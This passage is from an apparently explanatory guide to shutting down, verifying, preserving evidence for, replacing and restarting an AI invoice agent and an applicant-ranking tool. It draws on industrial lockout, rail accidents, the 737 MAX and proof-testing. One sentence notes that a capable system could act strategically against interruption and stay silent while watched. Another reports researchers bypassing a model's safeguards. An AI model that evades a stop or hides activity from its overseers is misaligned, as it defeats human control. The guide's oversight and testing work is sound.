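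An electrical worker must test the actual parts that people will touch, because current can reach them by another path or someone may have disconnected the wrong circuit. In the accounts department, the equivalent check is at the bank, because an administrator with a long list of credentials could easily cancel the wrong one and his own screen would still confirm a cancellation.

Above 600 volts, the worker must also check the test instrument immediately after using it, because a broken meter can show no voltage on a live wire. Similarly, a bank whose service is down refuses every request, so a tester learns little from a refusal until a request that should succeed goes through.

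### A checklist for the invoice agent

The following check adapts lockout to the invoice agent. It is based on the comparison with machines rather than on office trials, so a company should expect to revise it.

1. **Try the agent's access.** Using the agent's credential, order the bank to move one cent between two of the company's own accounts. Send the order directly to the bank, bypassing the gateway. Repeat the test with any token the agent still holds, and try a harmless entry in the ledger. Expect a refusal each time.
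2. **Check the test.** Send the same one-cent order with a credential that should work, and expect the bank to accept it.
3. **Read the bank's record.** Look for payments from the agent since the stop, including orders that are still waiting.
4. **Copy the logs.** Save them, along with the lists of queued and scheduled work, before anyone deletes anything.
5. **List what could still act.** Include helper agents, scheduled tasks, queues and jobs that the provider holds on its own servers. Cancel or block each one, and note who confirmed it.
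6. **Watch the bank's record** for long enough to notice an agent that is still running.
7. **Clear up and report.** Cancel any test order that is still waiting somewhere, write down the results, and tell the people affected.

The access test, a one-cent payment, comes first because it takes a minute and a failed stop costs €3,000 a minute. If the bank accepts the payment, the administrator should move to a broader stop at once and leave the rest of the list for later. A payment is a better test than a request for the account balance because a bank may treat permission to view the account and permission to make payments separately.

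The access test covers only the credentials that somebody remembered. The bank's record includes every payment from the account, whichever credential the agent used, so it also shows payments made with a forgotten one. It won't show payments from an account that nobody knew the agent could use.

The company needs the provider's help with the fifth step, because the provider may have accepted a batch of work to process overnight that would not show on the company's own servers. The accountant should ask for a written list of unfinished jobs, since a reply such as "we have stopped your agent" could mean only that the provider has ended the current session.

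The last step comes from OSHA's *Typical Minimal Lockout Procedure*, which tells workers to return the start control to "off" after trying it, because the machine might otherwise start when the power comes back. Similarly, a one-cent test payment left in a queue could go out when the system is turned back on.

### How long to watch

Suppose a tool is still running and acts at random at an average rate r. Divide a period t into n short intervals. The chance that the tool acts in any one of them is about rt/n, so the chance that it stays silent in all of them is about (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches:

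P(silence) = e^(−rt)

At two actions a minute, three minutes of silence have a probability of e^(−6), or 0.25%. At one action a day, three days of silence have a probability of e^(−3), or 5%. The slower the tool, the longer someone has to watch:

| Usual pace | Silence that leaves 5% | Silence that leaves 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions a minute | 1.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| One every two minutes | 6 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
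| One an hour | 3 hours | 4.6 hours |
| One a day | 3 days | 4.6 days |

For 5%, the rule of thumb is to wait for the time in which the tool would normally act three times.

These percentages give the chance that a running tool would stay silent. The chance that a silent tool is still running also depends on how often attempts to stop a tool fail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts fail, and a running tool has a 5% chance of staying silent. Five of the 100 running tools would then be silent, along with the 900 that stopped, so five of the 905 silent tools, or 0.6%, would still be running. If half of all attempts failed, the figure would be about 5%.

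The formula applies only when the tool has work to do. On a Friday evening with no unpaid invoices left, an agent that is still running makes no payments. Someone should therefore watch the agent while invoices are waiting, or add a test invoice.

This reasoning fails for scheduled tasks, because they don't run at random times. If the agent instead paid 960 invoices in a single batch at 02:00 each night, it would average two payments every three minutes over the day, and the formula would put the probability of ten minutes of silence at only 0.13%. But the agent would be silent between 16:30 and 16:40 every day, whether or not the stop had worked. A month-end task could stay silent for weeks and then run.

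Retries cause a similar problem because some programs wait longer after each refusal. A program that waits one minute before its first retry and doubles the wait each time will be silent for more than eight hours before its tenth. Perez adds that a sufficiently capable system can act strategically against an interruption. Such a system could also stay quiet while people were watching.

A better check for a scheduled task is to start it by hand and see whether the bank refuses its payments. Staff must do this only after the one-cent test payment has failed, because otherwise the check could itself pay 960 invoices. If nobody can start the task by hand, IT staff should watch what happens at its next scheduled time.

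A lack of new scores is evidence that the ranking tool is off only if it normally scores applications as they arrive. A thousand applications a week is about six an hour, so if people are applying at the usual rate, a tool that is still running has about a 5% chance of producing no scores in half an hour. If the tool scores everything on Monday morning, an unranked list on Tuesday is no evidence that it is off.

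### Telling people that the stop has worked

The people who asked for a stop also need to know what is happening. On 25 August 2013, smoke and a burning smell entered a London Underground train at Holland Park station. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a passenger pulled an emergency alarm as the train was leaving, and the train stopped within about five metres, but its doors stayed locked.

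The driver responded over the intercom, probably to the carriage where the first alarm had gone off, but thought the passengers were shouting about a fight rather than a fire. He then called the control room and left his cab to investigate. Passengers in the other carriages heard nothing from him, and one passenger feared that he was incapacitated. Passengers set off six more alarms. After about 100 seconds, they began climbing over the barriers between carriages, and about 13 of them, including at least two children, reached the platform this way. Staff opened the first doors about three minutes after the train stopped. There were no reported injuries.

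Smoke alone may not explain the panic. Three months later, a train at South Kensington station produced heavier smoke, and passengers reportedly stayed calm. That is only one comparison, but a similar evacuation took place at Clapham Common in May 2023. Railway Gazette reports that about 100 of the 500 passengers got out by themselves, some through broken windows. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) found that passengers became more alarmed when the doors stayed closed and they received no suitable information. It added that London Underground's failure to fully retain the lessons of an earlier incident may have contributed.

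The first message should go to the entire department, not just the accountant, because her colleagues can also see the duplicate payments and any of them might call the bank and freeze the whole account. It should include who stopped the agent and when. A second message could explain that the bank now refuses the agent's orders, but that six earlier ones may still go out. Without that warning, the payments at 16:24 would look like proof that the stop had failed. Nobody should describe the agent as "off" until the checklist is complete.

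### Keeping the system off

A stop can also work at first and fail later. On the night of 5 July 2013, a driver parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running, which supplied air to the locomotives' air brakes. He tested whether the hand brakes would hold the train, but left the air brakes on during the test. The train didn't move, so he considered it secure and went to a hotel.

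According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014), the hand brakes on a parked train provided only a third of the force needed to hold it, and the air brakes supplied the rest. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down at 23:58, as the railway's instructions required, and air began to leak from the brakes. The train started to roll at 00:58 and derailed in a town, killing 47 people.

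To test whether the bank rejects a cancelled credential, an administrator has to send a one-cent payment order that bypasses the gateway. If the order goes through a gateway that is already refusing all payments, the gateway will block it, and the test won't show whether the bank would have rejected it.

The train stood still for an hour after the engine stopped, but that didn't show it was safe, because the force holding it kept falling. The silence formula assumes a constant rate, so it doesn't apply to a hold that is weakening. After the derailment, some of the locomotives stopped on an uphill stretch, stood there for almost an hour and a half, and then rolled back towards the town.

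Software holds can also lapse. A temporary block may expire after 24 hours, or a network rule may disappear when someone restarts the machine that applies it. For each hold, IT staff should identify what has to keep working for the agent to stay off. The gateway's stop flag is a good hold in this respect because the agent stays blocked if the flag is lost.

People who don't know what is keeping a system stopped can undo the stop by accident. The firefighters followed instructions, and the railway employee who met them had no background in operating locomotives. The controller on duty knew that no engine was running but assumed that the driver had set enough hand brakes. Over the weekend, a technician who has never heard of the invoice agent might restore Thursday's settings to fix an unrelated fault. A note beside the settings that keep the agent off should explain their purpose and say whom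 to call before changing them.

OSHA requires workers to keep checking a machine when stored energy could build up again, and it requires an orderly transfer of locks at shift changes. For the agent, a program could repeat the one-cent test every ten minutes and page the person on call if the bank accepts the payment. If access came back just after a test, the agent could lose about €30,000 before the next one. A second program could monitor the bank's record and raise an alarm at the first payment, which would reduce the loss further. The test is still useful because it can reveal restored access before the agent uses it.

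### Preserving the evidence

After the Holland Park incident, maintenance staff found air pressure in a brake cylinder that should have been empty. The smoke almost certainly came from a faulty motor, but a sticking brake might have added to the smell. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch could not tell whether the brake had been faulty at the time, because separating the carriages had erased the computer log that would have shown it. At Lac-Mégantic, nobody was on the train when it began to move, but investigators could use the locomotive's surviving recorder to follow the loss of brake pressure almost minute by minute.

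Cleaning up after an AI agent can erase evidence just as easily. Deleting a helper agent may delete its history, and emptying a queue removes the list of what was in it. Someone should copy the following before the cleanup starts:

- the gateway's log, including the requests it refused
- the model's inputs and outputs
- the versions and settings of the model and the surrounding program
- the queues, schedules and list of helper agents
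- the bank's record
- a timeline of who did what during the stop

IT staff should also copy the running program's memory before they shut the computer down, if they can do so without letting payments continue. They should keep the copies in storage that the agent can't reach. The company should immediately ask the provider to keep its logs, which the provider might otherwise delete on a routine schedule.

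For the ranking tool, someone should copy the applicants' scores as well. Perez found that none of the forty AI governance documents surveyed fully explains what to preserve after a stop, so each company has to make its own list. Records about applicants contain personal data, so the list needs to include their deletion date.

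## Working without the AI tool and restarting it

Invoices keep arriving while the agent is off. If the accounts department has no other way to pay them, its staff will want to restart the agent before anyone has found the fault, and next time they may hesitate to stop it. The company therefore has to prepare another way to pay invoices in advance.

### Five kinds of fallback

| Fallback | What has to be ready | Main weakness |
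|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the tool | The old settings and instructions, and an old model that the provider still offers | May contain the same fault |
| Simple rules | A conventional program with its own credential | Handles only routine cases |
| Another provider's model | A contract, access keys, and instructions tested on that model | No help if the fault is in the company's own software or data |
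| Manual work | Trained staff with working log-ins and written steps | Slow |
| Suspending the service | A list of deadlines and a message to the people waiting | Lasts only until the first deadline |

The choice of fallback depends partly on why the AI tool was stopped. If the provider has withdrawn its model, an older model or a competitor's may do the job. If the agent is paying invoices twice and nobody knows why, neither is safe, because if the ledger is at fault, another model that reads it may also pay them twice. In that case, the company should rely on simple rules or people.

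While the agent is off, a conventional program could pay any invoice whose supplier, order number and amount exactly match an unpaid order, and leave the rest to the clerks. The program needs its own credential, because deactivating the agent cancels the agent's credential. The clerks also need working bank log-ins, and the bank may have disabled any that nobody has used for months.

The ranking tool is harder to replace. At three minutes per application, the recruiter spends ten hours a week reading the top 200, and reading all 1,000 would take 50 hours. An earlier version of the tool may well have the same bias. The recruiter could remove applicants who lack a licence the job legally requires, then read a random 200 of the rest. A random draw gives both groups the same chance, but it discards good applicants. For an important vacancy, borrowing a second reader or extending the deadline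 would be better.

### How fast the work piles up

Suppose 120 invoices arrive every hour and, while the AI agent is stopped, four clerks process 15 each per hour. The backlog grows by 60 an hour and reaches 480 after eight hours. The restarted agent can process 150 an hour, but 120 of those are new arrivals, so it clears only 30 old ones. Clearing the backlog takes 480 / 30 = 16 hours, or two working days.

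If *a* invoices arrive an hour, the clerks process *m*, and the restarted agent can process *c*, then a stop of *T* hours leads to:

catch-up time = T × (a − m) / (c − a)

With these figures, the agent needs two hours to catch up for every hour it is stopped. The catch-up time depends heavily on its spare capacity. An agent that could process only 130 an hour would need 48 hours to clear the backlog.

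The clerks can shorten the time needed to clear the backlog by continuing to work after the restart. Together with the agent, they would clear 90 old invoices an hour and finish all 480 in 5 hours and 20 minutes. The agent could also clear them overnight in a little over three hours if no new invoices arrive then, but a newly repaired agent would be making payments with nobody watching.

Combining fallbacks can prevent the backlog. If the matching program handles half of the invoices, 60 an hour remain, which is as many as four clerks can process.

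### What to pay first, and how many people need the skill

Without the matching program, the clerks can pay only half of the 960 invoices that arrive in eight hours, so they have to choose which to pay first. The stop and the catch-up together last three working days (24 working hours), so any invoice due within that time is urgent.

Suppose 200 are urgent. Clerks who worked in order of arrival would leave about 100 of them unpaid at the end of the day. If they sorted by due date, they could pay all 200 and 280 others.

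The 200 urgent invoices come to 25 an hour, which takes two clerks. Keeping up with everything would take eight. The company also needs to allow for holidays and illness. If each trained clerk is available on 80% of days, independently of the others, the company needs four trained clerks to have at least two at work about 97% of the time, and seven to have at least four at work equally often. Absences tend to coincide in August or during a flu outbreak, so the company actually needs somewhat more trained clerks than this.

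### Whether people keep the skill

Clerks who no longer process invoices may become worse at it. The best evidence at hand comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795) before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards.

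HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The study ran for only about seven months and compared two periods, so another change between them, such as in the doctors' workload, may explain part of the difference. The doctors may also have become less attentive without the AI, rather than less able.

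Matching an invoice to an order is easier than spotting a growth on a moving image, so clerks may lose less skill. But a clerk who joined after the agent arrived has never learned the work. Each of the seven clerks could process invoices by hand for half a day a month. Together they would handle about 420 of the month's 20,000 invoices, or 2%. No trial shows that this is enough practice, but it takes little time and keeps the log-ins in use.

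### What people can undo

A fallback deals with new work, but someone also has to repair what the tool has already done. How far that is possible depends on the action. An action is reversible if people can undo it completely, compensable if they can't undo it but can make up for most of the harm, and irreversible if they can do neither.

| Action | Reversible | Compensable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
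| Duplicate payment | The order is still waiting, so staff withdraw it | The supplier has the money and refunds it or deducts it from the next bill | The supplier has gone bankrupt |
| Email to a supplier | The email is still in the outbox, so staff delete it | The supplier has read a wrong payment date, so staff send a correction | The email disclosed another firm's confidential prices |
| Rejection of an applicant | Nobody has sent the rejection, so the recruiter changes it | The applicant has received it, but the vacancy is open and the recruiter invites them | Someone else has the job |

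An action can become harder to repair within hours or weeks. Staff should therefore start with the actions for which this will happen soonest, even if others are more expensive. For example, a duplicate payment to a regular supplier can usually wait until next week, but a wrongly rejected applicant may lose the job tomorrow.

On the first Friday in the example, the agent made 50 duplicate payments worth €75,000. Suppose 40 went to regular suppliers, who deduct the money from their next bills, and eight other suppliers send it back. If the last two never reply, the loss is €3,000 plus the staff time. People should handle the recovery, because the agent that paid the invoices twice might also request each refund twice.

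The ranking tool's errors are harder to repair because nobody knows which 60 applicants lost a place. If the bias lowered scores only slightly, most of them probably ranked just below the cut-off. The recruiter could read the applications ranked 201 to 250 in each of the ten weeks, without seeing the scores. Reading these 500 applications would take 25 hours. He should begin with the vacancies that are still open.

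### When someone else switches off the model

In June 2026, a US government order cut off every customer's access to two Anthropic models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., possibly without any notice.

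Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work stopped mid-task and that companies rushed to switch to competing models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Forrester's *Total Recall*, an analyst firm's commentary, considers substantial harm to large companies unlikely, because the models had been out for only three days and few companies had built them into their products. Neither gives figures. The two accounts are compatible because individual developers adopt new models faster than large companies do.

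If a model becomes unavailable mid-task, there is no time for a controlled stop. If the invoice agent had just sent an order to the bank, the surrounding program would still have to record it in the ledger without the model. A company can prepare for this by having the program, rather than the model, make the ledger entry.

Anthropic's other models remained available, so a company could return to the one it had used the week before. Gartner's *First Take* warns that an earlier version from the same provider is rarely enough for critical work. That warning is more plausible for a model that a company has used for a year and redesigned its work around than for one that was three days old.

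Full access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. If the invoice company's agent had depended on Fable 5, the company would have gone 12 working days without it. With only four clerks as a fallback, the backlog would have reached 5,760 invoices, and the restarted agent would have needed 24 working days to clear it. Four clerks can cover a stop of one afternoon, but a stop of several weeks requires a fallback that can process invoices as fast as they arrive.

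Congress may make outside stops more common. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two bills besides the AI Kill Switch Act. One, from 15 September, would have the US standards agency write standards for controlling AI agents. The other is the AI Emergency Button Act, from 24 September.

### What continuity guidance advises

Forrester recommends that companies test fallback models in advance, list every process that depends on a specific model, and use a software layer that can send work to different providers. It also advises asking suppliers which models their products use and whether they have tested their own fallbacks. Asking suppliers may be the most useful step for the invoice company, because the software firm chooses the agent's model.

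Forrester advises against simply moving to a provider outside the US, which would be subject to its own government and export rules. Gartner wants company boards to pay for backup options. Both firms sell advice on such projects, but a list of models and a tested alternative cost little compared with a month of unpaid invoices.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries published stricter advice in December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers systems that control physical equipment, such as dams and water-treatment plants. The guidance is voluntary. It tells operators to:

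- make sure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual work
- set thresholds at which they return to systems without AI, for example when its performance falls too low
- include ways to bypass or replace the AI system in their incident plans
- agree with suppliers on when AI features can be disabled, and keep control of this themselves
- ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud

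CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. CISA recommends teaching staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

The analysts mostly recommend replacing one model with another, while the agencies want a way to work without AI. Working without AI protects against more kinds of failure, including one that affects several providers at once. It is also easier for a plant, where the older automation may still be running, than for an office that switched off its old invoice software when it bought the agent. An office that still has such software should keep it working, at least for routine invoices.

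### Conditions for a restart

Repairing an AI tool should not by itself restart it, just as resetting a machine's emergency stop must not restart the machine. The invoice agent should meet five conditions before anyone restarts it.

**Someone knows the cause or has removed the risk.** The cause may be a setting that let the agent read last week's invoices as new. If the agent uses a language model, staff may never find out why it went wrong. They could instead have the gateway refuse any payment that matches one from the past year. This removes the known risk of duplicate payments, but an unexplained fault may have other effects, so the later conditions matter more.

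**Someone has tested the fix.** IT staff can run Friday's invoices through copies of the old and repaired agents that have no access to the bank. The old version should try to pay the duplicates, and the repaired one should not. If the old version also passes, the test hasn't reproduced the fault and can't show whether the repair worked.

The number of test invoices matters too. If the agent handles *n* representative invoices without an error, its true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce at least one error in 95% of such tests. The rate could still be 1%, or almost ten errors a day, after 300 error-free invoices, but it is probably below 0.1%, or about one error a day, after 3,000.

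**A named person approves the tool's return to use.** For the invoice agent, this could be the finance director, after the accountant and the administrator confirm that they have finished their checks. The software firm can supply evidence but should not approve its own repair.

**The tool returns in stages.** It should begin with work that people can still reverse:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Before the next stage |
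|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Prepare payments, each of which a clerk approves | No duplicate among the day's payments |
| Days 2 and 3 | Pay known suppliers at up to 60 invoices an hour, after holding each payment for an hour | Every payment in the bank's record has a matching invoice |
| Days 4 to 10 | Pay all suppliers at up to 150 an hour | The finance director approves normal use |

The company has to include these stages in its backlog calculation. If approving a prepared payment takes two minutes instead of the four needed to process an invoice, the four clerks can approve 120 an hour on the first day, and the backlog stays at 480. On the next two days, the agent handles 60 an hour and the four clerks together handle another 60, so the backlog doesn't grow. If the clerks went back to their other work on the second day, it would grow by 480 a day.

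**Staff watch more closely for a while.** During the first ten days, the gateway could halt the agent after one duplicate instead of three. This causes more false alarms, so the company should set a date for returning to the normal limit.

Restarting the ranking tool requires different evidence, because a good first week shows almost nothing about a small bias. The analyst could test the tool on thousands of paired applications before restarting it, then let it rank applicants for a single vacancy. The company would still need to spend months counting how many places go to each group.

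Fable 5's return on 1 July met most of the five conditions. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to find software weaknesses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, and that a US government testing centre examined the old and new safeguards. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, a process Perez calls a structured reopening.

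The restored model was slightly different, however. Anthropic says the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. When this happens, the service tells the user and sends the request to an older model. A company that had relied on Fable 5 in early June therefore had to repeat its own tests before restarting its tools.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how these conditions apply when lives are at stake. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor gave a wrong reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

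After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft keep flying and reminded pilots how to respond to such a fault. It estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after many other regulators had already done so. It allowed flights to resume 20 months later, on 18 November 2020.

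By then, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to push the nose down only once per event, and never to push harder than the pilots could counteract. The review also found problems that had not caused either crash. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found a weakness in the flight computers, and a later check found wiring that might short-circuit. Boeing would have missed both if it had fixed only the known cause and returned the aircraft that summer. A company repairing its invoice agent should also look for other faults while the agent is off.

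FAA pilots flew the certification tests in mid-2020. The agency's head, Steve Dickson, a former airline pilot, flew the aircraft that September and later signed the order that ended the grounding.

The MAX returned to service gradually. Airlines had to install the new software, separate the wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before it could carry them again. Pilots had to complete new simulator training. The FAA also inspected each newly built MAX itself instead of delegating the inspections to Boeing. Passenger flights resumed first in Brazil, in December 2020. European regulators approved the aircraft in January 2021 after their own review, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

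The long review made MCAS much safer, but approval to return did not mean that the rest of the aircraft was free of faults. In April 2021, airlines stopped flying about a hundred of the aircraft because of an electrical fault caused by a production change. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing.

### Pressure to restart early

Boeing repeatedly predicted that the MAX would return in 2019. Airlines had planned flights around it, and the grounding eventually cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Dickson told FAA staff to take the time they needed, and in December 2019 he told Boeing that its timetable was unrealistic. The FAA could resist pressure to move faster partly because it was not losing money every day. Similarly, a manager at the invoice company whose bonus depends on paying suppliers on time is a poor choice to approve restarting the agent.

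People who want an early restart are sometimes right. Within three days of the June order, about 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the US government reverse it, arguing that it took a tool away from people who defend computer systems (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Anthropic later found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws, which supports their case, though Anthropic had an interest in that result. The government's letter had not specified its security concern, so at first nobody outside government could tell what Anthropic needed to fix. This is another reason for a company to set its restart conditions when it stops a tool.

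A failed restart also lengthens the delay. Suppose the company turns the agent back on after eight hours, the duplicates start again immediately, and the company turns it off for another eight. The backlog is then 960 invoices instead of 480, and the agent takes 32 hours to clear it instead of 16. The company may also have more duplicates to recover.

The fallback affects how much pressure there is to restart the program. If four clerks work without the matching program, the backlog of unpaid invoices grows by 60 an hour, and the finance director has a good reason to hurry. If the program handles half of the invoices, the backlog stops growing, and she can wait for the test results.

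## How the procedure is tested and rehearsed

The invoice company now has a pause button, a checklist for confirming that the agent is off, and clerks who can take over its work, but may not need any of them for years. In that time, a clerk's bank log-in can expire, an administrator can change jobs, or a software update can disconnect the pause button, possibly without anyone noticing until the next emergency. The company has to test the procedure to find such faults earlier.

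### Six kinds of test

The table lists the tests from least to most realistic. The later tests cost more and carry more risk, so it makes sense to start with the cheaper ones. These can catch simple problems, such as an outdated phone number, that would otherwise make a surprise drill fail and waste the participants' time.

| Test | What happens | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
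| Review of the written procedure | Someone who did not write it checks every name, number and step | An old phone number, or a credential missing from the list | Whether any step works |
| Automated test of each stop point | A program triggers a stop and then tries a payment | A gateway that ignores the stop flag | Whether people would notice a fault and act |
| Tabletop exercise | The people involved talk through an invented fault | Disagreement about who decides | Technical faults, and whether people would do as they say |
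| Stop of a test copy | Staff stop a copy of the agent that is connected to a pretend bank | Half-finished payments, or duplicates after a restart | Differences between the copy and the real system |
| Announced live stop | Staff stop the real agent at an agreed time | Bank tokens that outlast the stop, or a fallback that does not start | Whether anyone would have noticed a fault |
| Unannounced live stop | Staff face a planted fault without warning | Slow detection and hesitation | Faults unlike the planted one |

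A newcomer to the department is a good person to review the written procedure, because experienced colleagues fill in missing steps from memory. The reviewer should also compare the procedure's list of the agent's credentials with the bank's own list.

An automated test can run every night at little cost, but it should cover the whole chain. BSI's *Nuclear power plants instrumentation and control systems important to safety*, a standard for periodic testing, covers everything from the sensors' connection with the process to the devices that act on it. In the accounts department, the chain runs from a duplicate in the bank's record, through the checking program and the stop flag, to a refused payment. If the test only sets the flag and checks for a refusal, it will pass even when the checking program no longer receives the bank's records. The company could instead send three planted duplicates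 through a test session and check that the gateway refuses the next payment.

Chemical plants test shutdown valves in a similar way. Closing a valve fully often halts production, so plants also use partial tests. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of university lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes these as moving the valve only 15% or 20% of the way. This shows whether the valve is stuck, but not whether it would close completely. Similarly, the test session shows that the gateway acts on a stop flag without interrupting real payments, but not that the real agent's session is tied to the right flag.

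A tabletop exercise takes about an hour. A leader describes a fault, and the others explain what they would do. The exercise may reveal that the finance director still expects a call before anyone pauses the agent. The leader can also make someone unavailable, for example by saying that the administrator is on a plane and asking who else can cancel the credential. But because participants are told about the fault and only describe their response, the exercise doesn't test whether they would notice the problem or could find the password they need.

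Staff can stop a test copy of the system hundreds of times, including at awkward moments such as just after the bank accepts a payment. But the copy may differ from the real system in a way that matters, as Summer Yue's dummy inbox differed from her real one.

The bank can find out how long its real tokens last and whether the clerks can log in only by stopping the live system. The stop must also be unannounced to measure how long people take to notice a fault, which took 12 of the 25 minutes on the first Friday in the example.

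### How often to test

A fault in a stop function does no harm until someone needs the function, so it can stay hidden for a long time. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, explains that the probability of a hidden failure keeps rising until someone reveals and repairs it. Engineers estimate the average chance that a protective function fails when needed, called the probability of failure on demand (PFD), as:

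PFD ≈ λτ/2

Here λ is the average number of hidden failures per year and τ is the interval between tests in years. A failure at a random moment between two tests stays hidden for τ/2 on average, so the function is out of order for about λτ/2 of the time. This approximation holds when λτ is well below 1.

Suppose the invoice agent's stop function develops one hidden failure in ten years, so λ is 0.1 a year. With yearly tests, the PFD is 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%. With monthly tests, it is 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.4%.

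In the earlier example, the agent goes wrong on one day in 200, or 1.25 times in a year of 250 working days. With yearly tests of the stop function, a faulty agent and a broken stop would coincide about once in 16 years, compared with about once in 190 years with monthly tests. These figures hold only if the two faults are independent, which is optimistic because one network failure could cause both.

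### Faults that the test cannot find

The calculation also assumes a perfect test. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, a perfect test is run under the same conditions as a real emergency, reveals every hidden failure, causes no new ones, and is followed by repairs that leave the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough.

If a test finds only a share k of the failures, the rest stay hidden until a full overhaul, or until an emergency reveals them. Control Global's *SIS*, an article for control engineers, describes this as a clock that keeps running for the untested faults until someone replaces or rebuilds the device. With T as the time between overhauls, the formula becomes:

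PFD ≈ kλτ/2 + (1 − k)λT/2

If the monthly test finds 80% of the failures and the rest stay hidden for five years, the failures it finds contribute about 0.3% and the hidden ones contribute 5%. The total of 5.3% is slightly worse than the result of a perfect test once a year.

| Testing | PFD |
|---|---|
| Yearly test that finds everything | 5% |
| Monthly test that finds everything | 0.4% |
| Monthly test that finds 80%, overhaul every five years | 5.3% |
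| Weekly test that finds 80%, overhaul every five years | 5.1% |
| Monthly test that finds 80%, complete test every year | 1.3% |

Running the same incomplete test every week instead of every month barely reduces the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Adding one complete test a year, such as a live stop, cuts it by three-quarters.

HSE gives several reasons why tests miss faults, and most of them have equivalents in an office. Testing can use up a component, such as a canister of explosion-suppressing powder or, in an office, a one-time recovery code for the bank account. A test may also fail to distinguish between redundant channels, such as the gateway and the bank, so the one-cent payment in the checklist goes directly to the bank.

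### Testing after each change

The formula suits parts that fail at random, such as a relay that corrodes. Software faults are "systematic", meaning that they come from the design or a later change and recur whenever the same conditions do. ISO's definition of a failure in machinery does not apply to items that consist only of software.

Suppose the company changes the agent, the gateway or their settings 24 times a year, and one change in 240 disables the stop function. That averages one hidden failure every ten years, but the company knows these failures can occur only when it makes a change. If it tests the stop function after every change, before payments resume, it can find a failure immediately. With monthly tests, a failure would stay hidden for about two weeks on average.

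Manufacturers of physical equipment give similar advice. SEW-Eurodrive's *Maintaining the STO function* tells users to test the function, which cuts a motor's torque, at least once a year and after maintenance work or any change to the safety system. Knight Capital's losses came partly from a feature that the company had moved and never retested.

The company cannot rely only on tests run after changes, because other firms make some of the changes. The bank may lengthen the life of its tokens, or the software firm may replace a connector, without telling the accounts department. A nightly automated test would catch some of these changes, and the live stops would catch others.

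### Test intervals in other industries

The trade article *EN ISO 14119:2013, the standard for guard interlocking devices* describes how often factories must test guards that workers rarely open. Faults appear only when someone opens the guard, so the standard requires a test every month for systems at the highest of five reliability levels and every 12 months for those at the level below.

The standard does not cover emergency stop buttons. *Emergency Stop Proof Test*, an observatory's engineering page, calculates that one test in 20 years would be enough in theory for some simple systems, but describes testing every six months to a year as best practice. The observatory has so many buttons that it splits the work into smaller tests, with each button due at least once a year.

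The guard standard, as quoted on the same page, recommends that the machine's control system prompt for each test and stop the machine if the test fails or nobody carries it out. The invoice company could program its gateway to block payments when the monthly test is a week overdue. The company could not then ignore a missed test, but payments could also stop because an administrator was away.

An office should base its test interval on how often people change the software, rather than simply copy a factory's intervals. *Proof test interval*, a page from a motor-drive manual, recommends the same monthly and yearly intervals, but says this recommendation typically concerns devices with electromechanical parts, such as relays and stop buttons. It adds that the drive's own stop circuit has no such parts. Software has no electromechanical parts either.

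The process industry's main standard, quoted in Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, bases the frequency of tests on the PFD calculation instead of fixing a number. For a new office tool, however, nobody knows λ. A guideline for oil and gas installations from SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, includes calculating new failure rates during operation and changing the test intervals accordingly. If two of the invoice company's first 12 monthly tests reveal a failure, its best estimate of λ is two a year, not 0.1, and the PFD is about 8%. Weekly tests would reduce it to about 2%, but the company should first find out why the stop function keeps failing.

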